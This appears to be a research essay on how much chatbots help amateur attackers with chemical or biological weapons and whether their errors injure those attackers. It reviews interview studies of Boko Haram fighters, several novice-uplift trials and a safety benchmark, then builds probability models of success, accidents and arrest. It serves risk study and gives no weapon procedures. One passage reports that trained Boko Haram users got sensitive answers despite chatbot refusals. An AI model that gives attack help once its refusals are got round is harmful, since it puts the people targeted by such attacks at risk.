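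Arrested plotters may be more careless than the average chatbot user, and carelessness probably raises the risk of an accident. But police usually arrest people before they finish, which prevents accidents that would have happened later. The record also leaves out an amateur who dies at home if nobody checks his chatbot conversations. The first bias makes accidents look too common and the other two make them look too rare, so the public cases cannot show how often AI-assisted amateurs injure themselves.

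The case lists also cannot show how much AI helped. They include only attackers who used AI, so they have no comparison group. A fair comparison would need similar attackers who did not use AI, and even then the two groups might differ. The least skilled people may be the most likely to ask for help, in which case AI users could fail more often even if the help improved everyone's chances.

### Juelich's study of Boko Haram

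Juelich's study avoids part of this problem because she asked former Boko Haram fighters about their work instead of relying on arrests and chat records. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it in July 2026 as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group known as JAS.

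HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they had used, and described asking for help before, during and after operations. They asked about explosives, weapons, tactics and secrecy. One said that fighters would ask the AI whenever they did not understand something clearly.

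According to former ISWAP members, foreign trainers linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders to use chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew about 30 to 50 people. Both factions then set up specialist units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to the specialists, who sent back answers.

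This arrangement may have reduced the damage from bad answers, because the people reading them had experience. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the Boko Haram units drew on bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. They were not amateurs in the sense used here. A lone amateur has to judge answers he does not understand, with nobody to check them, and may not be able to gain what these units gained from chatbots.

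A former JAS commander said advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful. A former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that they had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Some chatbots refused sensitive requests, but trained users said they could often get what they wanted anyway. HSToday adds that the study did not test whether users could get past the latest safeguards.

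The factions' use of AI remained conventional. Some former members told Juelich they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports that neither faction had managed to acquire chemical or other mass-casualty weapons. Juelich told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that public discussion of chemical and biological scenarios overlooks how such groups really use AI, as an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. Even a group with territory, money and technicians seems to have found AI more useful for improving its existing weapons than for acquiring new ones.

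The study does not measure how much the factions improved, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The fighters also had foreign trainers, years of combat experience, and newly captured weapons. A group that learns from all of these may give the chatbot too much credit, especially if outsiders have just presented it as a powerful new tool.

The interviewees were also recalling past AI use, most of it from 2023 and 2024. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the last interviews in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Either way, many interviewees were describing events from a year or more earlier. The chatbots they used were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the study may understate what the same people could get from a current model.

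The accounts are worth taking seriously because Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade and several interviewees described similar practices. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, also told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. The factions therefore probably used chatbots often and in an organised way, but it is much less certain how much their results improved.

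### Did AI make the fighters safer?

One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The Nigerian newspaper writer Ndagi reports that several former fighters said the same about the risks of trial and error. Interviewees also said they had used AI to build bombs that caused fewer casualties in their own ranks.

If a chatbot replaces some dangerous experiments with correct advice, it could both reduce accidental self-injury and make attacks more likely to succeed. This is quite plausible for an experienced bomb-maker, who can recognise and ignore some bad answers. It is the opposite of the usual picture, in which partial help leads an amateur to hurt himself.

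But the fighters' impressions are weak evidence about accident rates. Juelich could interview only survivors, which excludes anyone who died following a wrong answer. There is also no count of the group's accidents, or of the bombs it made, before and after it adopted AI. The earlier figures on IRA bomb-makers have the same weakness.

News Times' *Six terrorists die in own bomb explosion in Borno* (2026) describes an explosion on May 16, 2026, that killed six suspected ISWAP members while they were allegedly assembling a device. One of the dead was a suspected bomb expert, and three other people were reportedly seriously injured. Nothing in the report connects the accident to AI, and one explosion cannot show whether such accidents have become more or less common. The explosion does show that making bombs was still dangerous for the group, despite its experience and dedicated AI unit.

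### Eighteen deaths and eight successes

According to Juelich's study, defensive trenches stopped ISWAP fighters from attacking a Nigerian military base. A former member recalled seeing motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and said the group had used AI to learn how to do it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), which cites the study, reports that 18 fighters died while practising the jump and eight mastered it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* gives the same figures, but it draws on the same study and so doesn't independently confirm them. In a later assault, fighters crossed the trenches.

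The trenches had stopped ISWAP's assault before the practice began. Eighteen fighters died learning to jump, but afterwards the group could get across. The danger to the attackers had increased along with their ability to reach other people. Counting only the training deaths would make the practice look like a disaster for ISWAP, even though it helped the group in its next assault.

The second judgement needs care because crossing a trench is only part of an attack. The database's editor tentatively matches the assault to one at Kukawa on November 25, 2024, and cites a Nigerian news report from the time whose web address refers to a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram there. If the match is right, the crossing worked but the assault went badly for the attackers. The news report does not mention AI, so the account of AI's role rests on later testimony.

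AI's share of the responsibility for the 18 deaths is also unknown. The idea came from a film, and the fighters might have practised without a chatbot. Without its advice, more of them might have died, or they might have given up after the first few deaths. The advice may also have been sound and the jump simply very dangerous. The episode shows that harm to the attackers and success can rise together in an attempt that uses AI, but not that AI caused either increase.

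ISWAP could also afford losses that would stop an individual. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that everyone who practised either died or mastered the jump. Eight out of 26 succeeded, or about 31%. If a group puts n people through the same training and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one learns the skill is:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (18/26)ⁿ

With one person, this is 31%. With five it is about 84%, and with ten about 97%. The risk to each person is the same in all three cases, but an organisation that is willing to lose most of its trainees can be almost sure of ending up with someone who can do the job. (The real chance per person is uncertain, because some fighters may have dropped out or survived with injuries.)

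If a lone amateur's first serious mistake kills him, his intended victims are no longer in danger from him, whereas ISWAP sent the next rider. But several amateurs who have never met can together get a result similar to the group's. If ten of them each took the same risk, about seven would die and three would succeed, even though each was more likely to kill himself than to learn the skill.

A failed motorcycle jump mainly endangers the rider, but if the ten people were working with toxic materials at home, some of the seven fatal failures could also injure others.

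## Experiments on AI help and AI errors

Experiments supply the comparison group that the lists of attackers lack. Researchers let some people use AI and a search engine, give others only the search engine, and compare the results. The results of recent trials seem to conflict, in large part because the researchers gave people different tasks. AI made novices about three times as accurate on difficult biology problems, helped them a little in the laboratory, and did not detectably improve the science in their plans for a chemical attack.

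### Written plans

The largest trial to cover chemical weapons, by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, appeared in July 2026. About a quarter of its 527 novices planned chemical attacks, and the rest planned biological, radiological or nuclear ones. Experts graded every plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. The AI was an unnamed model that had not yet been released.

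The novices worked under three conditions:

- The first group planned for a day with a search engine only, then came back for a second day to revise their plans with AI.
- The second group planned with a search engine only and did not come back.
- The third group had AI from the start.

This design separates two kinds of help. *Generative uplift* is help in creating a plan from nothing, which the researchers measured by comparing the third group with everyone who had planned without AI. *Revisionist uplift* is help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing each revised plan in the first group with the original. For at least one type of weapon, both effects were statistically significant but went in opposite directions. An amateur who wants an existing terrorist manual checked may therefore get much more or much less help than one who starts with a blank page.

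A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale and appeared in both comparisons. Only the gain for radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and a retest found no material uplift.

For chemical weapons, AI did not detectably improve the technical quality of the plans in either comparison. It did improve the operational side of revised plans, such as avoiding the police, and this gain came close to the threshold. But nobody revised a plan with only a search engine, so some of the improvement may come from four more hours of work.

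The graders also disagreed about how dangerous the revised chemical plans were. Specialists in terrorism and security put the average chance of successful delivery at 28%, while the technical experts put it at 11%. Even the technical experts may have overestimated the danger. They gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of causing mass casualties (at least 100), but only 11 of the 387 chemical plots in the POICN database (about 3%) caused that many, and some of those plotters belonged to large organisations. Novices with a day or two to plan seem unlikely to succeed almost four times as often.

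The graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, the highest share for any weapon type. Yet the plans written with the model's help were technically no better than those written with a search engine, so expert-level instruction from a model does not necessarily make its users more capable.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which AI had a large effect on how well non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. If 20% had succeeded without AI, for example, that would mean about 54% succeeded with it, not 94%.

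The two results are compatible. Models have learned from many laboratory protocols, which are a standard kind of document. An attack plan has to cover much more, including subjects that have little reliable writing about them.

### Problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

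Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% for novices with only the internet to just over 17% for novices with AI. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is another ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat the internet-only group on seven of the eight tests. They also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question.

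The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which the AI group scored 0.53 and the other group 0.58. Both groups had received the scientific paper the task was based on, and AI may add little once somebody has the right document. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 0.49, experts 0.33 and novices with AI 0.25, about half the model's own score. This resembles the medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which people failed to pick out correct diagnoses that the chatbot had given them. But Zhang's novices still did much better than people without AI, whereas Bean's participants did worse than their comparison group.

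### Work at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without.

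In each group, one person who completed the procedure had not made the protein. A novice may thus pass every visible check without knowing that the procedure failed. The numbers are too small to estimate the effect of AI, and experts helped participants when they got stuck, help that a lone attacker would not have.

The main laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

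The study had five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The results for individual tasks are more informative, especially alongside a count of people who got part of the way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the completion rates. The last two columns come from subtracting the people who finished a task from those who reached an official milestone in it.

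| Task | Finished, with AI | Finished, internet only | Reached milestone but did not finish, with AI | Reached milestone but did not finish, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 5 people | 7 people |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 10 people | 4 people |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | – | – |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 6 people | 2 people |

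(Virus production has no entry in the last columns because its milestone measured something different from success. More people in the AI group succeeded than reached the milestone.)

AI helped most clearly with growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

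The result for assembling DNA looks more like incomplete uplift. More people with AI reached the milestone, but slightly fewer finished. Ten reached the milestone but did not finish, compared with four in the other group. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the participants' requests for materials fit the same pattern. People with AI made their first request sooner, but they were not noticeably quicker to request the right materials, because the models often gave them wrong answers.

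Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. (Active Site counts 16 of 17, presumably because it divided the tasks differently.) The steps are not independent evidence, because anybody who reached the fourth step of a task had also completed the third, so a small lead at the start can show up at every later step. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

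The result on the core tasks also does not rule out a useful effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When all the tasks were pooled, AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI in mid-2025 therefore probably gave novices a modest advantage in the lab, and a very large one is unlikely.

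Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a finding from the British institute that sounds less reassuring: novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM. But this doesn't show that the LLM made them more capable, because novices may also succeed without one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

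### Why paper, computers and benches give different answers

A novice can hand in a model's answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their participants often did this. The AI group's answers were longer and had the step-by-step style typical of a model. At a bench, the novice has to recognise the equipment, handle the material and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the eight-week trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a movement or a healthy sample looks like.

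Gupta and colleagues told their graders to judge each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This is sensible for finding where AI helps, but it doesn't capture how a mistake affects later stages. Someone who gets a stage wrong either has nothing to take to the next one or, in chemistry, may have something they did not expect.

A small average effect is also weak evidence of how much AI helps the most capable novices, who are the most likely to carry out an attack. In the eight-week trial, participants had to grow cells before they could produce a virus, so completing the core sequence essentially meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were 5% and 7%, which suggests that the same few able people tended to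 succeed at both. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test also had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully.

Bench trials are therefore the best guide to what an amateur could do, but they leave out a lot. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so participants didn't have to acquire anything or work in a kitchen. They also didn't have to hide from the police.

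### Biology is an imperfect guide to chemistry

No published trial seems to have compared novices doing bench chemistry with and without AI. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of AI uplift with human participants or graders. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, and the tenth covered a mix of weapon types. All the bench trials on the list were in biology.

Such a trial would not need a dangerous product. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum post written after the release of Claude Opus 4, proposes giving untrained people equipment, a model and a harmless task in biology or chemistry. Its author thought a university would probably refuse because putting untrained people in a laboratory raises safety problems. One reply said that Anthropic had run practical tests for biological risks but not for chemical ones. Active Site mentions chemical synthesis as a possible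 extension of its own trial.

No one has run such an experiment yet, and there are reasons to expect either result. Living cells can die from contamination or neglect over several days, and a novice may not see why. Chemistry doesn't have that difficulty, and Danzig thought that trained people could largely follow a recipe. Written instructions from a model might therefore help more with chemistry than with biology. But the large trial of attack plans found no technical gain for chemistry, although the graders rated the model's chemical instruction far more highly than its biological instruction (69% against 19% at expert level).

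The consequences of failure differ even more. A novice's mistake in one of these biology trials usually kills the cells or ruins the sample, and the novice starts again, but a mistake with toxic chemicals can injure the novice and end the attempt. A trial that allows unlimited harmless attempts will therefore overstate how often novices would eventually succeed at dangerous work.

It could also give a wrong estimate of how AI affects the risk of injury. In the cell-growing task, people with AI needed a median of three attempts to succeed, and people without it needed four. If each attempt at a hazardous task carried an independent 5% chance of an accident (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident would be about 14% over three attempts and 19% over four. AI would then have lowered the risk per success, but it also got more people to start tasks and reach the later steps. If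 those later steps were the dangerous ones, total accidents could still rise.

### Accidents, unsafe acts and misplaced confidence

None of these trials reported accidents as an outcome or compared how often the two groups did something unsafe. The researchers were measuring other things, so things may still have gone wrong.

The laboratory trials could hardly have measured serious accidents. All participants in the eight-week trial had safety training, used low-risk materials and were supervised by safety officers. The Los Alamos researchers went further, arguing that a trial must use no hazardous materials and that no likely mistake should be able to create any. That is the right rule for protecting volunteers, but it means a bench trial can measure only how far a novice gets with AI help, and not how often the novice would have been hurt along the way.

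The written plans cannot fill the gap either, because their score combines self-protection and evasion. A low score could mean that the attacker would probably be poisoned or that the police would probably stop him.

The evidence on confidence is better. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their answers, and both groups were badly overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. AI therefore narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but left it large.

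But AI also made people more confident, which can increase the number of confident mistakes even as each confident person becomes more reliable. As an invented example, suppose 20 out of 100 people are certain without AI and 40 are certain with it. Using the accuracy figures above, 13 people would be certain and wrong without AI, and 22 with it. This matters for accidents because people who doubt an answer may stop before acting on it.

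About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers. Checking on a computer takes only time, but an amateur with no teacher may have no way to check a chemical claim except to try it.

Experience with AI in the laboratory seems to reduce people's trust in it. Between the second and eighth weeks of the long laboratory trial, AI users became less confident that AI was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. The AI users had spent weeks seeing some of its advice fail. Someone making a first attempt with a toxic chemical hasn't had that experience, and probably trusts AI about as much as the people who had never tried it in a laboratory.

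Wrong answers can also simply waste time. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak confused volunteers by repeatedly telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Wrong instructions that people can follow are more worrying, because only those can cause an accident. Counts of hallucinations do not separate the two kinds of error.

### Wrong safety advice

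*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests safety knowledge directly, with 765 multiple-choice questions and the 404 scenarios mentioned earlier, in which models must identify hidden dangers and respond to complex, high-stakes situations. The researchers tested 19 models and found flaws in all of them. Models were weakest when a scenario was complicated and they had to adapt what they knew. Extra training on safety material greatly improved the smaller models, but other techniques helped surprisingly little.

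Conditions in an amateur's home are probably closer to those in the complicated scenarios than to those in the multiple-choice questions. A normal laboratory has suitable equipment, labelled materials and somebody who knows what to do in an emergency. A person working at home may have none of these and may not think to mention it. The benchmark's prompts also make clear that safety is the subject. An amateur might ask only how to do something, and the model would then have to identify the danger and raise it unprompted.

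Bad advice can injure someone who intends no harm. In 2025, doctors described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT and changing his diet. He became paranoid, had hallucinations and spent about three weeks in hospital.

The doctors did not have a record of the man's conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had told him. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. That makes his account plausible but does not show that he would have stayed well without AI. He had already decided to experiment on himself and might have found the same idea on a website. Hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots by then, so one case also does not show how often this happens.

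The case is still relevant to amateur chemistry because the man followed the advice for about three months without any early sign of his mistake. He also had some education in nutrition, which evidently did not protect him. A little knowledge may make someone confident enough to act on an answer but not able to see what is wrong with it.

### What newer models have changed

All of these results come from models that are now out of date, and the scores on knowledge tests are the most outdated. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, was the only test on which Zhang's novices clearly beat every model working alone, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model. Leading models now score far higher than that on the full exam. Zhang and colleagues used only its biology-related questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the novices' advantage has almost certainly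 disappeared.

The *LabSafety Bench* scores date from 2024 and should no longer serve as estimates of leading models' safety knowledge. The general warning that a model can miss a hazard in an unfamiliar setting is harder to dismiss. Better knowledge would help, but a model still cannot account for conditions in someone's kitchen that the person has not described.

Some of the laboratory evidence is probably out of date too. The wrong answers that held people back in the DNA task came largely from poor analysis of genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised AI tools released since their trial make far fewer such errors. At Los Alamos, the imaginary red button seemed to go away when the researchers switched to a different version of ChatGPT. With a late-2026 model, more of the ten people who got stuck in the DNA task might finish it.

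The gap between the information a model can provide and what a novice can do with it should last longer, because it depends partly on the novice. In the eight-week trial, participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both findings could change as people get used to AI and models get better at prompting users for missing details. The estimated 1.4-fold improvement is therefore a baseline for mid-2025, and the effect today is probably larger.

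### Safety advice helps attackers too

If models become better at safety advice, most of the people who benefit will be students, hobbyists, cleaners and others with no wish to hurt anyone, and their families and neighbours will benefit too. But the same advice could keep an attacker uninjured for long enough to reach other people. *LabSafety Bench* counts knowing how to avoid an injury as a good result, while Gupta and colleagues count the attacker's own protection as part of the attack.

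An accident that injures an attacker may also stop the attempt, and it may bring the fire brigade and then the police. One estimate cited earlier is that fires and explosions reveal 20% to 30% of the illicit drug laboratories that the authorities know about. Good safety advice could prevent some of these accidents and so remove some chances to catch someone. The former Boko Haram fighters who said that AI had reduced casualties in their own ranks were describing much the same benefit to attackers.

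Accurate warnings about danger can also make some people give up. Khaled Khayat abandoned his plan to make explosives partly because it seemed too dangerous. If a chatbot had wrongly reassured him, he might have continued, with more risk to himself and others. Advice on how to manage the danger, however, may help people continue.

An invented example shows how the benefits and harms might compare. Suppose a million ordinary people handle hazardous chemicals with a model's help, and one in 10,000 would normally be injured. If better advice halves that risk, it prevents 50 injuries. Suppose also that accidents would normally stop two of ten would-be attackers, and that better advice halves this number too. One more attacker then continues. If he has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of attacks rises by 0.05. The additional attacks would cancel out the benefit only if each injured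 an average of 1,000 people.

Most chemical attacks injure far fewer people than that, but Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway injured more. The comparison also depends on how much of the advice is new. Many hazardous products already carry warning labels, so a chatbot may prevent fewer than 50 injuries, and the attacker can read the same labels.

The effect also depends on the type of advice. A warning that something is too dangerous to try at home is useful to almost everybody and gives an attacker very little. Detailed help with surviving a procedure that has no ordinary purpose mainly benefits the person attempting it, although it may also protect neighbours. Leaving errors in safety advice so that attackers injure themselves would be a bad response, because there is often no way to distinguish attackers from other users, and an attacker who poisons himself in a block of flats may also poison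 his neighbours.

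## A simple model of how partial help shifts the balance

The trials could not measure the risk of injury, but a small probability model can show how that risk interacts with the progress that AI help makes possible. The numbers below are invented unless credited to a source. They show how the outcomes depend on each other, not how likely they are. The three stages are abstract and don't represent particular tasks or chemicals.

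### One attempt

At each stage, the person passes with probability p, has an accident with probability a, or fails harmlessly. An accident injures the person and ends the attempt. The chance of attacker success, S, is the chance of passing all three stages:

S = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

People can have an accident only at a stage they reach, so the chance of an accident, H, is:

H = a₁ + p₁a₂ + p₁p₂a₃

If p = 0.2 and a = 0.05 at every stage, then S = 0.008 and H = 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.062. In one version of the model with AI help, the help raises the chance of passing each of the first two stages to 0.6 but leaves the third at 0.2. In a riskier version, errors in the help also raise the chance of an accident to 0.15 at each of the first two stages.

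| | Success (S) | Accident (H) | Harmless failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.8% | 6.2% | 93.0% |
| Help on two stages | 7.2% | 9.8% | 83.0% |
| Riskier help on two stages | 7.2% | 25.8% | 67.0% |
| Last stage impossible, no help | 0% | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Last stage impossible, help on two stages | 0% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

In the second row, no stage is more dangerous than before. Accidents rise by more than half only because more people get past the first stage and face the hazards of the next two.

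*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues, for biological weapons, that even very large gains at the early stages may not raise the chance of success much while a later stage remains a bottleneck. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this common reassurance about success, which stays at zero if p₃ = 0, but accidents still rise from 6.2% to 9.8%.

The reassurance is also weaker if the last stage is very hard but not impossible, because help on the earlier stages still multiplies the share of attempts that succeed by the same factor. With p₃ = 0.02, help on the first two stages raises S from 0.08% to 0.72%, which is still small but nine times as high as before, as in the main example.

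The stage that the help improves also matters. Raising either p₁ or p₃ alone to 0.6 triples S. But help at the first stage increases accidents from 6.2% to 8.6%, while help at the last stage leaves them at 6.2% because no further hazard follows it.

### Trying again

Suppose a person tries again after every harmless failure and stops only after a success or an accident. Call the chance of eventual success V. The person either succeeds now, with probability S, or fails harmlessly, with probability 1 − S − H, and is back where they started:

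V = S + (1 − S − H)V, so V = S / (S + H)

This gives a chance of eventual success of about 11% without help, 42% with help and 22% with the riskier help. So errors that greatly increase the danger to the attacker roughly halve the chance of success, but the attacker is still about twice as likely to succeed as without any help.

At baseline, it would take an average of 14 attempts to reach either a success or an accident, and few people would be that persistent. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how long people would keep working on a biological weapon. He used past plots, a survey of experts and forecasters, and, as a rough check, data on diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of those who put in a given amount of effort would put in twice as much. Of those who work for a month, he estimated that about a third would last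 three months and 8% (range 2% to 30%) would last a year.

If each attempt takes a month, this pattern means that roughly one person in n is willing to make at least n attempts. Writing F for the chance of a harmless failure, the chance of eventual success becomes:

V = S × (1 + F/2 + F²/3 + …) = (S/F) × ln(1/(S + H))

| Chance of eventual success | One attempt | Most give up early | Nobody gives up |
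| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.8% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Help on two stages | 7.2% | 15% | 42% |
| Riskier help on two stages | 7.2% | 12% | 22% |

Errors in the help protect the intended victims only by preventing further attempts. They give victims no protection from an attacker who tries only once, and little from one who would soon have given up anyway. Both attackers still face the extra danger from the errors, and so do the people around them.

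### Arrest, and when help raises the chance of success

Let d be the chance that an attempt ends in arrest when it would otherwise have been a harmless failure. For someone who never gives up, the chance of eventual success is then S / (S + H + d).

Partial help changes the three quantities to S′, H′ and d′. It makes eventual success more likely when:

S′ / (S′ + H′ + d′) > S / (S + H + d)

Multiplying out and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves:

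S′ / S > (H′ + d′) / (H + d)

So help raises the chance of eventual success when it increases S by a larger factor than the combined chance of an accident or arrest. In the example without arrests, the riskier help multiplies the chance of success by 9 and the chance of an accident by 4.2. The accident chance at the first two stages would have to reach about 34%, nearly seven times its baseline, to cancel the gain.

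A higher accident risk offsets weaker help much more easily. The eight-week laboratory trial suggested that AI multiplied success at a typical biology task by about 1.4. If the first two stages improved by that factor, S would nearly double, but raising the accident chance at each of those stages from 5% to 9% would be enough to offset the gain. AI that helps slightly but introduces serious errors can therefore make an amateur less dangerous to the intended victims over repeated attempts, though not in a single attempt.

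Research on terrorist plots gives some idea of the effect of arrest. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, models a plot as lasting until it is carried out or the authorities stop it. According to IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014), Kaplan's work implied that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the share of plots they detect from 80% to 89%. In the formula here, with the baseline values of S and H, doubling d from 0.28 also raises the share of persistent attackers who are arrested from 80% to 89%.

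If d stays at 0.28, adding AI help lowers the share arrested from 80% to 62%, or to 46% with the riskier help, even though the police are just as good as before. More attempts end in success or an accident, which leaves the police fewer chances to step in. Eventual success rises from 2.3% to 16%, or to 12% with the riskier help.

Chat records might increase d, but in this example no increase could cancel the gain, because the first attempt with help has a 7.2% chance of success, compared with 2.3% for a persistent attacker without help. To offset this, the police would have to stop attempts that would otherwise succeed, which would reduce S.

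Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) include this effect in *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks*. They built a network of linked probabilities from 287 recorded chemical attacks and the judgement of four experts. In their most common scenario, an attack had a 46% chance of success, which fell to 24% when police prevention was at its strongest. These figures should not replace S, because the recorded attacks come from the Global Terrorism Database, which omits anyone who never set out, so they describe something closer to the last stage. The four experts also supplied the probabilities that link police prevention to success, rather than deriving them from the cases. Still, as an illustration, if there were no arrests after failed attempts, halving p₃ would reduce a persistent attacker's chance with the riskier help from 22% to 12%.

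### Injuries to other people

Let b be the average number of other people injured in an accident, and B the average number injured in a successful attack. The expected number of injuries to others per attempt is:

b × H + B × S

If b = 1 and B = 10, then 1,000 attempts at baseline injure 142 other people, 62 in accidents and 80 in attacks. With help, the total rises to 818, with 98 injured in accidents and 720 in attacks. With the riskier help, accidents injure 258 and attacks still injure 720, for a total of 978.

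If each accident also injures the person who caused it, and successful attackers are unhurt, the number of other people injured for each attacker injured is:

b + B × S/H

It is 2.3 at baseline, 8.3 with help and 3.8 with the riskier help. Even the riskier help, which quadruples the attackers' own injuries, shifts the balance towards other people, because successes rise by more than accidents do. The only quantity that AI help changes in this expression, if b and B stay the same, is S/H, the number of successes per accident. Turning it upside down shows what moves it:

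H/S = a₁/(p₁p₂p₃) + a₂/(p₂p₃) + a₃/p₃

Raising any p makes at least one of these terms smaller and none of them larger. So help that gets more people through any stage without adding danger always shifts the balance of harm towards other people. Help shifts the balance towards the attackers only if it makes some stage more dangerous, by enough to outweigh the rise in successes.

When the last stage is impossible, all injuries to others come from accidents rather than attacks. Per 1,000 attempts, these injuries rise from 62 without help to 98 with help and 258 with the riskier help. The ratio of others injured to attackers injured stays at one throughout, so it does not reflect the fourfold rise in injured bystanders.

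An exception is the case where the last stage is impossible and nobody gives up or gets arrested. Everyone then eventually has an accident, with or without AI, and help only makes it happen sooner, after an average of 10 attempts instead of 16. But with d = 0.28, the police stop most people at baseline before they have an accident, and help raises the share who eventually have one from 18% to 26%, or to 48% if it is the riskier kind.

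### More people trying

All these totals also grow with the number of attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can attract new attackers and speed up existing ones. Their companion paper on hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), calls a higher chance of success per attack "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift".

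The number of accidents depends on who the extra people are. Suppose the last stage is impossible, so no attack can succeed. Without AI, 1,000 people each try once. With AI, the same 1,000 people get the safer kind of help, and 1,000 less careful newcomers join them and face the accident risks of the riskier kind. Accidents rise from 62 to 356, and with b = 1, nearly six times as many bystanders are injured.

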